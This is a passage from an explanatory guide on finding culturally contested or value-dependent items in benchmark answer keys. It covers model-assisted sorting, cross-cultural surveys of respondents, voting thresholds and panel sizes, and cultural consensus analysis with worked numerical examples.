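F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low, so a model can't get a high F1 by putting only the question it is surest of in class C. But it can do fairly well by putting every question there, which on these 100 questions would give a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. The model's F1 was 0.82, only 0.11 higher. Over all four classes, it agreed with the human labels on 69 of the 100 questions.

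F1 also depends on how common value questions are. In the invented benchmark, 80 of the 1,000 items are contested. If these were the only value-dependent items and the model made errors at the same rates, it would find about 63 of them. It would also wrongly mark about 143 of the other 920, since it marked 7 of the 45 test questions that were not in class C. Precision would fall to 63 ÷ 206, or about 0.31, and F1 to 0.44. Exam questions may be easier to sort than chat messages, and newer models may do better, so this example shows only that an F1 measured on one collection may not hold for another.

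Even at that precision, the model could save work, because a person would have to read 206 items instead of 1,000. The 17 value-dependent items it missed are a bigger problem. *Re³Culture* could discard good questions because it had plenty, so precision mattered more there. Someone cleaning a reasoning benchmark needs high recall, so they should tell the model to mark doubtful cases, and they should also read a random sample of the items it leaves unmarked.

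### Several defensible answers, and differences between cultures

Class C questions are not always contested, so *Re³Culture* added two tests that used language models to imitate people. Models from several developers answered each question, sometimes as a member of a particular culture and sometimes without a role. Each time, they had to rank the two to four most important values, make a decision and justify it.

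A panel of three models then judged whether more than one ranking of values was defensible. A question passed if different rankings led to different decisions, or to the same decision with substantially different strategies and justifications. The second kind of disagreement can matter less in a multiple-choice benchmark. If one reader would return a lost wallet out of honesty and another out of concern for its owner, both choose "return it", so the same answer key works for both.

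The other test looked for differences between cultures, because people everywhere may be torn between the same two options. A model compared the answer for the target culture with the answers for up to six other cultures, one from each of six broad groups. It scored each pair from 0 (equivalent) to 2 (fundamentally different) on value priorities, decision and justification. The team took the median of each score over the pairs and kept a question if

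median for priorities ≥ 1, and

median for decision + median for justification ≥ 1.5

Suppose the six comparisons score 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 for priorities, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 for the decision, and 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 for the justification. The medians are 1, 0 and 1.5, so the question passes, even though the two cultures make the same decision in four of the six comparisons. Including such a question suits a dataset about people's reasons. Someone checking an answer key should use only the decision scores, and should check each pair as well as the median, because the key is wrong for any culture that decides differently.

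These tests can suggest which items to put to people, but people still need to answer them. When the team compared models' role-played answers with those of real participants, the role-played answers varied less and generally matched adults under 45 better than older adults. An item on which older and younger Koreans disagree could therefore easily look settled. The team relied on participants as well as the models. Participants rated each candidate question for its importance to their culture, its distinctiveness and its realism, and answered only those they rated at least 4 on all three.

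### Answers that vary by place for factual reasons

A question can have different correct answers in different places without involving any norm. For *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) collected open-ended trivia questions in English and had a model translate them into seven other languages. One was about how long the Twin Towers took to build. The answer in English and Arabic was 11 years, for the World Trade Center in New York. In Korean it was 4 years, for the LG Twin Towers in Seoul, and in Chinese 6 years, for a pair of towers in Tianjin.

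This question is unclear under the procedure above because every reader needs to know which towers it means. Once the question names the building, it has a factual answer and the disagreement ends. Naming the country in Mara's item may not end the disagreement there.

Roh and colleagues report that 2,356 of their 3,000 questions, or 73.9%, had a conflicting answer in at least one language, but 2,356 is 78.5% of 3,000. All eight percentages in their table of conflicts fit a total of about 3,187 questions, so the researchers probably used a slightly larger set to calculate them. Either way, about three quarters of the questions produced a conflict.

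That doesn't mean three quarters of trivia questions have answers that depend on where one lives. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, searched the web and wrote an answer for each language, with instructions to give the local answer if it differed. Human annotators then checked the questions with conflicting answers. In the largest group, 1,032 questions, the answers differed over which person or thing a name referred to, as with the towers. But the examples also include who has won the most Grammys, the American music awards, and who won the television show *America's Got Talent* in 2015. Both questions have the same correct answer in every language, at least on a given date, so a different answer is either a mistake or out of date.

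Under their guidelines, annotators also counted questions that involve "subjective norms", such as a country's national dish, so the set may include a few value-dependent questions. When answers differ between languages, the builder has good reason to reread the item, but still has to work out why the answers differ.

### Six invented items, sorted aloud

> A grandmother thinks it fairest to divide 60 sweets equally among her five grandchildren. How many does each child get? (A) 10 (B) 12 (C) 15 (D) 20

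The question about the grandmother gets the label "logic" because she has already made the value judgment about what is "fairest." A reader who thinks the youngest child should get more will still divide 60 by 5.

> Which side of the road should a driver keep to? (A) The left (B) The right

This question is unclear because every reader needs to know the country to answer it. If the builder adds "in Kenya", traffic law determines the answer, and the item becomes a question of local fact with the answer A.

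> What do guests at a wedding in Japan usually give the couple? (A) Money in a decorated envelope (B) A live animal (C) A bag of rice (D) A pair of shoes

This question is about a custom, and a survey of Japanese wedding guests would settle it, so its answer is a local fact. As with Mara's dinner, rewording it to be about what guests *ought* to do would make it a norm item.

> Daniel's mother can no longer live alone. He has a spare room, and she can afford a good care home nearby. She would be happy with either. What should Daniel do? (A) Invite her to live with him. (B) Help her move into the care home.

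Because the item includes a sentence about the mother's wishes, two people can know everything relevant and still disagree about what a son owes his mother. The label is therefore norm or value, and the item is probably contested. Without that sentence, a careful sorter might label the item "unclear".

> A guest arrives half an hour late for dinner at a friend's home. How does the host most likely feel? (A) Annoyed (B) Untroubled (C) Frightened (D) Proud

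The first hard case is the question of how a dinner host feels when a guest arrives late. It calls for a prediction about the host's feelings, so the answer depends on the host's norm about punctuality, not the reader's. A reader who considers lateness perfectly acceptable can still predict that a host in a punctual society will be annoyed. Many sorters would mistakenly choose the norm label because a norm is involved. The item is unclear because it omits where the dinner takes place, which everyone needs to know to answer it. It becomes a local fact once the builder names the place, provided that hosts there mostly react the same way. Commonsense benchmarks contain many questions about feelings and motives, so it helps to check whose norm the answer depends on.

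> A doctor learns that an adult patient is dying. The patient's son asks the doctor not to tell her. What should the doctor do? (A) Tell the patient. (B) Tell only the family. (C) Ask the patient how much she wants to know.

The other hard case could be labeled either a norm item or a local fact. As written, the question mentions no exam, country or professional code, so the reader has to weigh a patient's right to know against her family's wish to protect her, which makes it a norm item. In a licensing exam, a professional code might require one of the options, and the item would then be a local fact about that code. A sorter who finds the question in a set of medical exam questions should check whether the exam's code covers the situation before changing the label. Even if it does, "What does the code require?" would be a clearer question than "What should the doctor do?".

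### Where sorters go wrong

Many sorting mistakes come from relying on vocabulary or subject headings. A sorter who searches for "should" and "fair" will wrongly flag the questions about the sweets and the driver, and one who checks only subjects with "moral" or "ethics" in the title will miss the question about the cannula.

Another common mistake is to treat an item as requiring cultural knowledge when it only mentions a cultural detail. Thellmann and colleagues told annotators to mark cultural or regional knowledge only if it was necessary for a correct answer. For example, adding prices in naira, Nigeria's currency, requires no knowledge of Nigeria. Their three annotators still each gave a different answer about the type of knowledge required on 23 of 500 items. Confusing "cultural" with "regional" does little harm in this kind of screening if both labels refer to facts that someone can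 look up. Confusing a fact with a norm does more harm, because the benchmark builder then either trusts a doubtful answer key or discards a good item.

People who sort questions have the most trouble noticing their own norms, and a model can have a similar blind spot. Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 apply their scheme to 217 MMLU questions, and it found only 61.7% of the culturally sensitive ones. While developing the instructions, they had noticed that it tended to overlook Western philosophical terms and unstated American settings. On their native items from the Nordic and Baltic countries, it found 96.2% of the sensitive questions but made the opposite mistake more often, marking 35 of 181 culturally agnostic items as sensitive. A builder who tests a sorting model only on non-American material may therefore overestimate its performance on an American benchmark.

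Models are also unreliable at judging whether a norm is widely shared. In tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 classified 70% of universal norms, such as the prohibition of torture, as specific to a culture. Six other models misclassified fewer than 3% of them. But when asked about one country at a time, some of those six linked nearly a third of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country. Two people who relabelled 100 of the norms from scratch reached a kappa of 0.78, on the same chance-corrected scale as the Danish 0.25. Because a model's verdict can change with the form of the question, it doesn't establish that a norm is shared, and the builder still has to ask people from the cultures concerned.

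## Collecting answers from people in each culture

After reading the items, the benchmark builder has a list of suspected ones, but only people from the cultures concerned can show which of them are contested. Suppose the invented 1,000-item benchmark has 80 suspected items, and the builder wants 30 answers to each from culture X and 30 from culture Y. If each person answers 40 items, the builder needs 60 people per culture. Asking about all 1,000 items would require 750 people per culture, so reading the items first is worthwhile.

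### Whom to ask

Respondents should know a norm from living with it. For *BLEnD*, a benchmark of everyday knowledge from 16 countries and regions, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) recruited native speakers who came from the place in question and had lived there for more than half their lives. They could not fully apply this rule to North Korea because they found very few people to ask.

Online recruitment platforms such as Prolific are convenient but cover the world unevenly. Myung and colleagues had to recruit directly for eight of their 16 places, including Ethiopia and Algeria. Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, found the major platforms inaccessible in Ghana, so they advertised on social media and wrote to institutions. They recruited 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers. Benchmark builders who recruit only through platforms will tend to leave out the countries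 where an American answer key most needs checking.

Screening can also distort a sample. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), which extends BLEnD for a competition between language systems, used a 30-question qualifying test and attention checks. Such checks should test whether people read carefully, because testing whether they give the usual answers removes dissenters whose answers the builder needs.

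Language models are not yet good substitutes for respondents. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. None recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whose respondents had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Newer models may do better, but using a model that underestimates these differences would make contested items look settled. Human respondents who consult a chatbot can introduce the same error, which is a good reason to forbid it, as Ousidhoum and colleagues did.

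### Three ways to ask about the options

Respondents usually see all the options and pick the best one. As Mara's dinner showed, a split vote could mean either that people disagree about the norm or that they find two options acceptable and had to pick one. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking respondents to mark every option they find acceptable, or to rate each option on a scale without seeing the others.

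The table shows what 100 people in country X would answer in each case if they gave 5 to an acceptable option and 1 to an unacceptable one.

| What people in X think | Votes for the best option, A to B | Accept A | Accept B | Mean rating of A | Mean rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 accept only A, 45 accept only B | 55 to 45 | 55% | 45% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| All 100 accept both | 55 to 45 | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

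*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes the general point that when a rater could find more than one option reasonable, picking one captures less information than selecting all the reasonable ones. Ratings also capture how reasonable the rater finds each option, but their mean can mislead. A mean of 3.2 for option A could come from two opposed camps, as in the table, or from 100 people who all find it passable. The builder should therefore look at the spread of the ratings. Comparing options within a country is also safer than comparing means between countries, because people in one country may avoid the ends of the scale.

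The wording of the "select all" format affects the answers, because some people stop early when told to tick everything that applies. *Does “Yes or No” on the Telephone Mean the Same ...?* (Smyth, Christian and Dillman, 2008) reports that people endorse significantly more options when they answer yes or no to each one. In 2018, Pew Research Center asked 4,581 American adults about bad experiences in their families, giving half a list to tick and the other half a series of yes-or-no questions. Its report, *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’*, concluded that the yes-or-no questions gave more accurate results. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* found no difference when both formats appeared as grids, so the layout may matter as much as the wording. The safest choice is a separate yes-or-no question for each option, in random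 order.

In all three formats, respondents need a way to say that none of the options fits. Myung and colleagues let respondents say that a question did not apply to their culture, that it had no specific answer, or that they did not know. Without these choices, someone from a region where guests eat from a common dish would have to answer the question about Mara's plate.

Respondents should also not see the existing answer key. In ScopeBench, annotators confirmed or rejected a proposed label, and Liang and colleagues report that the annotators were unanimous on 97.44% of the norms kept. Some of that unanimity comes from the two-of-three filter described earlier, but agreeing with a proposed label is also easier than arriving at it alone.

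### Rating each option alone

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) introduced rating each answer option separately as a way to check existing answer keys. They took 125 items each from Social IQa, which describes a social situation and offers three answers to a question about it, and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Five people rated each of the 1,000 options, and no one rated more than one option of the same question. They used a scale from an earlier study, with ratings of 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) and 5 (very likely).

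The option with the highest mean rating differed from the answer key in 56 of the 250 items (22.4%). One of these items is about Ash, who failed a test, retook it and "redeemed themselves". The question is how Ash will feel as a result.

| Option | The five ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest mean, but the key is one of the other two options. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that the key should be "proud". Its lead of 0.6 over "relieved" is about the size of the standard error of that difference (0.62), and it depends on a single rater. If the person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, the two options would have tied at 4.8. Since different people rated each option, nobody knows whether that person would have preferred "proud".

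The ratings show that the item has at least two very good answers. Four of the five raters found relief likely or very likely, and all five rated pride that way. Which feeling comes first depends on facts the item omits, such as whether Ash expected to pass. The item would count as unclear under the sorting procedure described earlier.

Palta and colleagues also showed people all the options and asked them to pick the best. Each item got five votes, and five more if no option had a majority with a lead of at least two. The winner matched the answer key in over 87% of items. Even among the items the ratings had flagged, people's choices matched the key about 70% of the time. Voting therefore misses many items that ratings catch, because a slight preference shared by most people looks the same as a clear right answer. People also tended to agree less on the best option when the two highest-rated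 options had similar mean ratings.

Some flagged items will be false alarms because means of five ratings are noisy. But when Palta and colleagues read the flagged items, they found a prominent fault in nearly all of them, most often ambiguity or options that did not fit the question. They found no such fault in most of an equal number of unflagged items. The method is good at finding items to reread, but it does not supply a new answer key.

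Palta and colleagues acknowledge that all the raters were in the United States. The 22.4% figure shows how often American ratings depart from the key, but it doesn't measure how often Americans and Ghanaians would disagree. The scale also measures how likely an answer is, which suits a question about Ash's feelings. For "What should Mara do?", the scale should run from unacceptable to acceptable.

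### Ratings from more than one country

In a study by Acquaye and colleagues, the first author, who is Ghanaian, chose 200 commonsense questions whose official answers Ghanaians would probably reject. Ghanaian and American volunteers wrote answers, and people in both groups then rated how likely each answer was. For a question about saving coins, the top-rated answers were a susu box in Ghana and a piggy bank in the United States, each with a mean rating of 5.0. In a last round, people picked the best of four options. Of 225 questions, 175 passed this check.

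Acquaye and colleagues looked for questions that would divide the two countries, so their results do not show how common such questions are. Many of the questions are also locally factual because they concern objects and habits.

The survey behind the study by Eriksson and colleagues comes closer to measuring norms. People rated each combination of 15 behaviours and ten situations, such as laughing at a funeral. Most respondents were students. Eriksson and colleagues found that the student averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample, but the full sample was mostly students, so this is weak evidence that students answer as other people do. A benchmark builder who wants to know what older people in a country expect still has to survey them.

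*NormViz* (2026) asked people from 16 countries to classify each image in a pair separately as culturally appropriate, inappropriate or neither. The benchmark kept 3,272 of 8,456 pairs, after removing those with bad images, no majority label or the same label on both images. Three people judged each pair, so requiring a majority is a weak test of agreement. If they chose among the three labels at random, at least two of them would agree on a given image 78% of the time.

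### "What would you do?" is a different question from "What is expected?"

People can know a norm and not follow it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) measured the difference by asking the same people about the norm and about what they would do themselves. The study recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific. Each person read seven of 63 scenarios in which someone can either follow a local norm or do as they prefer. In one scenario from the paper's collection, which is close to Mara's, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, or leave some food to show satisfaction.

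The two questions were "What would you personally do if you were the actor?" and "What would most people in this situation consider appropriate?" The table gives the share of answers that favoured the personal preference over the norm.

| Respondents' country | Would do it themselves | Think most people find it appropriate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
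| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

Brazilians were more willing to break the norm themselves than to say that others would approve. In South Africa and the United States, people were stricter with themselves than they thought society required. Borah and colleagues suggest that these people may choose to be polite even when they don't think it is required.

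The smaller gaps may be due to chance. If 40 people took part in each country, each percentage is based on about 280 answers, and the margin of error on a gap is roughly 8 points. Only Brazil's gap is clearly larger than that. (The paper counts 4,098 valid judgments, but 200 people answering two questions about seven scenarios would give only 2,800, so the count probably includes other answers, such as ratings of importance.) In a separate regression analysis, however, the effect of the question did differ significantly between countries.

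A 12-point gap between wordings can reverse the answer key on a close item. If 56% of Brazilians say that most people would expect Mara to finish her food, but only 44% would finish it themselves, the two wordings produce opposite keys. Changing the wording also shifts results by different amounts and in different directions across countries, so a benchmark builder cannot correct for it with a single adjustment.

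The study is limited as evidence of any one country's norms because its scenarios were often set abroad, so the Brazilian figures include Brazilians' guesses about other places. The instructions also described one choice as following the local expectation, which partly reveals the answer to the second question. Benchmark builders who want an answer key should ask people only about the place where they live and leave such labels off the options.

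Borah and colleagues also found that people agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. This fits earlier psychological research, which found that people see more variety in their own group than in others. Agreement among outsiders therefore doesn't show that an answer key is sound, since they may share a stereotype.

For Mara's item, the builder could ask each respondent in X:

- For each action, would most people where you live find it acceptable?
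- Which action would you advise?
- Is anything about this situation unusual or unclear where you live?

Answers to the first question, which is about the norm, show whether several actions are acceptable. Answers to the second show whether people endorse the norm they report, and answers to the third can reveal missing facts.

### Keys built from regional votes

BLEnD and its extension build answer keys from people's responses on a large scale. Myung and colleagues began with 500 open questions on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. Usually five people in each place answered each question, giving up to three answers each. Reviewers merged answers that meant the same and counted the votes. The most popular answer received an average of 3.16 out of five possible votes.

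For the multiple-choice version, Myung and colleagues counted the answer with the most votes in each place as correct and took the wrong options from other places' answers. They removed a question if anyone in any country said it did not apply, if more than three people did not know the answer, or if every answer had only one vote. Under these rules, an answer with two votes out of five could still count as correct.

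The leading answer in such a small vote could easily change with different respondents. Suppose half of a population favours one answer, 30% a second and 20% a third, and five people give one answer each. The population's most popular answer comes first alone in only 50% of such panels, ties for first in 22.5% and loses in 27.5%.

Ousidhoum and colleagues extended the data to 33 combinations of language and culture, recruiting at least five local speakers for each new one. They still used the option with the most regional votes as the key, but annotators then read each finished item and flagged it for removal if another option was also correct. This check is particularly useful when wrong options come from other countries, since the most popular children's snack in France, for example, may also be common in Spain.

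The check probably misses some items, because the annotators knew which option was the key and only had to object to it. A stricter test would ask a second group to mark every acceptable option without showing them the key. Most of the new questions were also translations of the originals. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) warns that moving a question to another country in this way eventually distorts it, so respondents should be able to object to the question as well as the options.

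### What "four of five agree" proves

Many projects accept an answer if four of five people give it, as the ETHICS team did for its short scenarios. If a share p of the population favours an option, and the five people are a random sample, the option passes with probability

P(pass) = 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p) + p⁵

The first term is the chance that exactly four people choose the option, and the second is the chance that all five do. For p = 0.7 this gives 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.528. The table compares this five-person panel with larger panels that also require 80% agreement.

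| Share of the population favouring the option | 4 of 5 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% | 8% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

An option that only half the population favours passes the five-person test 19% of the time. When the population is evenly split between two options, either could pass, so the item gets a key in 37.5% of panels, and which option becomes the key is random. On Mara's item, with its 55 to 45 split, "finish the food" would pass in 26% of panels and "leave a little" in 13%.

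These errors add up over a benchmark. If 100 two-option items include 50 with 90% support for one option and 50 with an even split, about 46 of the first group and 19 of the second would reach 80% agreement among respondents and be accepted. Nearly three in ten of the accepted items would have a key that half the population rejects.

A fixed percentage threshold is also harder to meet on some panel sizes than on others. Acquaye and colleagues required 75% agreement among panels of four to seven people, which means at least three of four, four of five, five of six or six of seven. An option that 70% of the population supports would meet the threshold 65%, 53%, 42% and 33% of the time, respectively. The Ghanaian panels were larger because more Ghanaians had volunteered, so the threshold was harder to meet for Ghanaian answers than for American ones.

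### How many people are enough

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more answers per item or on more items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that three to five people per item is common practice. They resampled three datasets of safety and offensiveness ratings to find the cheapest design that could reliably distinguish a better model from a slightly worse one. On two of the datasets, metrics that compare the whole spread of answers mostly needed 40 to 100 people per item. On the third, which contains toxic comments, one to ten were often enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 responses per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking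 Probability* (2024) found the opposite when the goal is to rank systems, with one rating on each of many documents giving more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many.

That disagreement matters less here because all three studies concern comparisons between systems, where errors on single items can average out. Someone checking an answer key needs to know whether a particular item has an agreed answer, and data from other items won't help. For an evenly divided item, the 95% margin of error on the share choosing an option is about 44 percentage points with five people, 18 with 30 and 10 with 100. Thirty people can distinguish near-unanimity from an even split, but not 55% from 45%. That is usually enough for an answer key, since neither 55% nor 45% justifies a single correct answer.

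Results also depend on whether the same few people answer every item. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) recruited five people from each of five regions of India, and each person answered all 611 questions. If one of a region's five respondents has unusual habits, the other four must all agree for an answer to pass. An answer with 90% support among ordinary respondents would then pass 66% of the time instead of 92%, and this could affect hundreds of questions. Pandita and colleagues found that ignoring the dependence between one person's answers makes results look more certain than they are. Spreading the items over more people, with fewer items each, reduces the problem.

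### Minorities within a country

Madhusudan and colleagues tested whether India has one set of everyday customs, an assumption behind country-level benchmarks such as CulturalBench. They accepted a region's answer only if at least four of its five respondents agreed. Of the 132 questions with an accepted answer in all five regions, 52 (39.4%) had the same answer in every region. When asked about harvest festival games, for example, South Indians named the bull-taming sport jallikattu, while Central Indians named kite flying.

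Small panels can create false regional differences but cannot explain most of this result. If every region were evenly split between the same two answers, all five would pass the test less than 1% of the time. The strict definition of agreement matters more, because "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers. The 39.4% also leaves out questions where at least one region had no accepted answer. Even an answer with 90% support everywhere would pass in all five regions only 65% of the time, so the lack of an accepted answer is poor evidence that a region is divided.

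A national panel can easily miss people who follow a minority custom. If they make up 10% of the population, a random panel of five includes none of them 59% of the time. The panel would need 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Real panels can be less representative than random ones. Myung and colleagues mention that their five respondents sometimes came from the same locality, so any agreement among them may reflect only local custom.

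Recruiting more people does not solve the problem if the builder counts only the majority. Suppose 80% of a country's people finish their food, and the other 20%, who all live in one region, always leave a little. "Finish the food" would pass the four-of-five test 74% of the time, and it would still pass 58% of the time if the test required 40 of 50 people to agree. A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the national share, but the answer key remains wrong for everyone in that region.

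The builder should therefore recruit a separate panel for each group likely to differ, and store every vote with the respondent's region, age and first language. If the panels disagree, the item is contested within the country. When builders do not know in advance which groups to separate, consensus analysis can help find them by comparing who agrees with whom across many items.

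## Testing whether a group shares one answer

A vote on a single item shows how many people chose each option, but not why some people didn't choose the most common one. They may follow a different norm, or they may have misread the question or guessed. Their answers to other items help distinguish these cases, because people who follow the same norms keep agreeing with each other across items, while people who guess agree only by chance.

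Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) turned this idea into a method, consensus analysis, in *Culture as Consensus*. Anthropologists often don't know the right answers to their questions about a culture, or which of the people they interview know them. The method estimates both from the pattern of agreement among the answers. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most. Benchmark builders need the method mainly to check first whether the respondents share an answer key at all.

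The method makes three assumptions. First, one answer key applies to everyone in the sample. Second, respondents answer independently, so two people agree only because both know the key or because a guess happened to match. Third, a person's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every item. Romney and colleagues call this chance the person's competence, D. Someone with a competence of 0.8 knows the group's answer to 80% of the items and guesses on the rest. The term is misleading for questions of value, where a respondent with low "competence" may simply hold another view.

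Items are rarely equally hard, but in simulations by Romney and colleagues the method still worked with fairly large differences in difficulty. It does more harm when respondents don't answer independently. This is another reason to forbid chatbots, because respondents who consult the same one will agree with each other whatever people in their culture think.

### Correcting agreement for guessing

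Take two respondents with competences D₁ and D₂, answering items with L options each. They both know the answer to a share D₁ × D₂ of the items, and on those they always agree. On the rest at least one of them guesses, and if guesses fall evenly over the options, the two answers match one time in L. So

observed agreement = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) ÷ L

and, solving for the product,

D₁D₂ = (L × observed agreement − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

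If two people agree on 70% of four-option items, the product is (2.8 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.6. With two options, the same 70% gives only 0.4, because guessers would agree half the time. Agreement on 25% of four-option items gives 0, because pure guessing would produce that much agreement.

A product of 0.6 doesn't say how competent either person is. Both could be at 0.77, or one at 0.95 and the other at 0.63. A third respondent resolves this by adding two more products:

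D₁ = √(D₁D₂ × D₁D₃ ÷ D₂D₃)

Six people form 15 pairs, and each pair gives one equation, so there are 15 equations for six unknown competences. Usually no set of competences fits all 15 exactly, so the software picks the set with the smallest total squared error.

### Six people who share a key

Suppose six people answer ten questions about visiting and hospitality, each with four options. Question 1 is about Mara's dinner, and option A is to finish the food while option B is to leave a little.

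| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Estimated competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | C | B | D | C | A | B | B | C | D | A | 0.86 |
| Ben | A | D | D | C | A | B | B | C | D | A | 0.86 |
| Chi | A | B | A | C | A | B | B | C | D | A | 0.86 |
| Dev | A | B | D | B | C | B | B | C | D | A | 0.69 |
| Eli | A | B | D | C | A | D | A | C | D | A | 0.69 |
| Fay | A | B | D | C | A | B | B | A | B | D | 0.52 |

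Ada and Dev agree on seven items, Ada and Fay on six, and Dev and Fay on five. The corrected figures are 0.60, 0.47 and 0.33. From these three pairs alone, Ada's competence is √(0.60 × 0.47 ÷ 0.33), or about 0.92. Dev's is 0.65 and Fay's is 0.51. The last column of the table uses all 15 pairs.

Each person's vote is then weighted by their competence to estimate the key. A vote from someone with competence D multiplies the odds of the chosen option over any other option by 1 + L × D ÷ (1 − D). This factor is about 26 for Ada, 10 for Dev and 5 for Fay, so Ada's vote counts for about as much as two votes from people like Fay. On Mara's dinner, Ada chose C and the other five chose A, which puts the odds for A over C above 10,000 to 1. These odds are far less impressive than they look, because they depend on the assumption that a single key exists.

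The test of that assumption uses eigenvalues. Imagine giving each person one number and filling in a table by multiplying the numbers for each pair. If there is one key, a single list of numbers, the competences, should reproduce the whole table of corrected agreement. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the table the best such list reproduces. The second measures how much another list can add once the first has done its work. (Nobody is paired with themselves, so the square of each person's competence goes in those cells.)

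Here the first eigenvalue is about 3.5 and the second is below 0.1. A common rule of thumb is that the first should be at least about three times the second. Romney and colleagues want the first to be "several times" as large as the second, the remaining ones to be small, and every competence to be positive. Invented answers like these are tidier than real ones, for which a ratio of four or five is already a good result.

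### The same test with two keys

Suppose Dev, Eli and Fay come from a region with other customs but still agree with the first three people on items 8 to 10.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | C | B | D | C | A | B | B | C | D | A |
| Ben | A | D | D | C | A | B | B | C | D | A |
| Chi | A | B | A | C | A | B | B | C | D | A |
| Dev | B | C | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | A |
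| Eli | B | C | C | D | D | D | A | C | D | A |
| Fay | B | C | C | D | B | A | A | C | D | A |

Any two people from the same region agree on eight items, a corrected agreement of 0.73, while any two from different regions agree on three, a corrected agreement of 0.07. If all six people shared one answer key, no set of competences could produce both figures, because competences high enough to give 0.73 within each region would also give 0.73 between regions.

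With 0.73 in the cells for each person paired with themselves, the eigenvalues are 3 × (0.73 + 0.07) = 2.4 and 3 × (0.73 − 0.07) = 2.0. Their ratio is 1.2, so the group fails the test. The second list of numbers is positive for Ada, Ben and Chi and negative for Dev, Eli and Fay, so a builder could use it to find the regional split without having thought of separating the regions.

Without the test, the builder might have used the most popular option on each item as the correct answer. That would give the second region's answers on items 1 to 3, the first region's on items 4 to 6 and a tie on item 7, a combination of views that nobody in either region holds.

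### How the method does on real answers

Romney and colleagues first tested the method on 41 students, using 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions with known answers. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71, a ratio of about five. The students' competences, estimated without the answer key, correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores, and the estimated key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. With only four students, two strong and two weak, the estimated key was still right on 37.

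They then applied it to beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people judged whether each disease is contagious, their answers passed the test easily. The first factor (the best list of numbers) accounted for 69% of the variation in agreement and the second for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. When 23 people judged whether each disease calls for a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, the first factor accounted for 23% and the second for 20%, and 11 of the 23 had negative scores on the first factor.

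To check whether the townspeople formed two camps with opposite ideas of hot and cold, Romney and colleagues analysed only the 12 people with positive scores. The first two factors were again almost equal, at 24% and 22%, whereas in the invented example each region would pass on its own. The townspeople seem to have neither one shared key for remedies nor two, though they share one for contagion. A builder therefore has to run the test separately for each topic as well as for each country, because passing on table manners is little evidence of agreement on duties to parents.

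### Contested items that survive a pass

A group can pass the test and still disagree about some of the items. Suppose two equally large camps each know their own key perfectly, and the keys differ on a share q of four-option items. The eigenvalue ratio is then

ratio = (3 − 2q) ÷ 2q

If the camps give different answers to 8 of 40 items, q is 0.2 and the ratio is 6.5, so the group passes the test by a wide margin. The ratio falls to 3 only when the camps differ on 15 items, and the question about Mara's dinner could easily be one of them.

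Small groups are also easy to miss. In a sample of 30 respondents, suppose 24 share one key perfectly and six share another that matches the first only as often as chance. The eigenvalues are 24 and 6, a ratio of 4, so the sample passes the rule of thumb. The six would get competence scores near zero. Before dropping such people as careless, a builder should check whether they agree with each other.

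Romney and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the answer to any particular item, because they cannot prove that the item belongs with the rest. Passing the test supports the answer key as a whole, so the builder still has to compare the groups' votes item by item to find the items on which they disagree.

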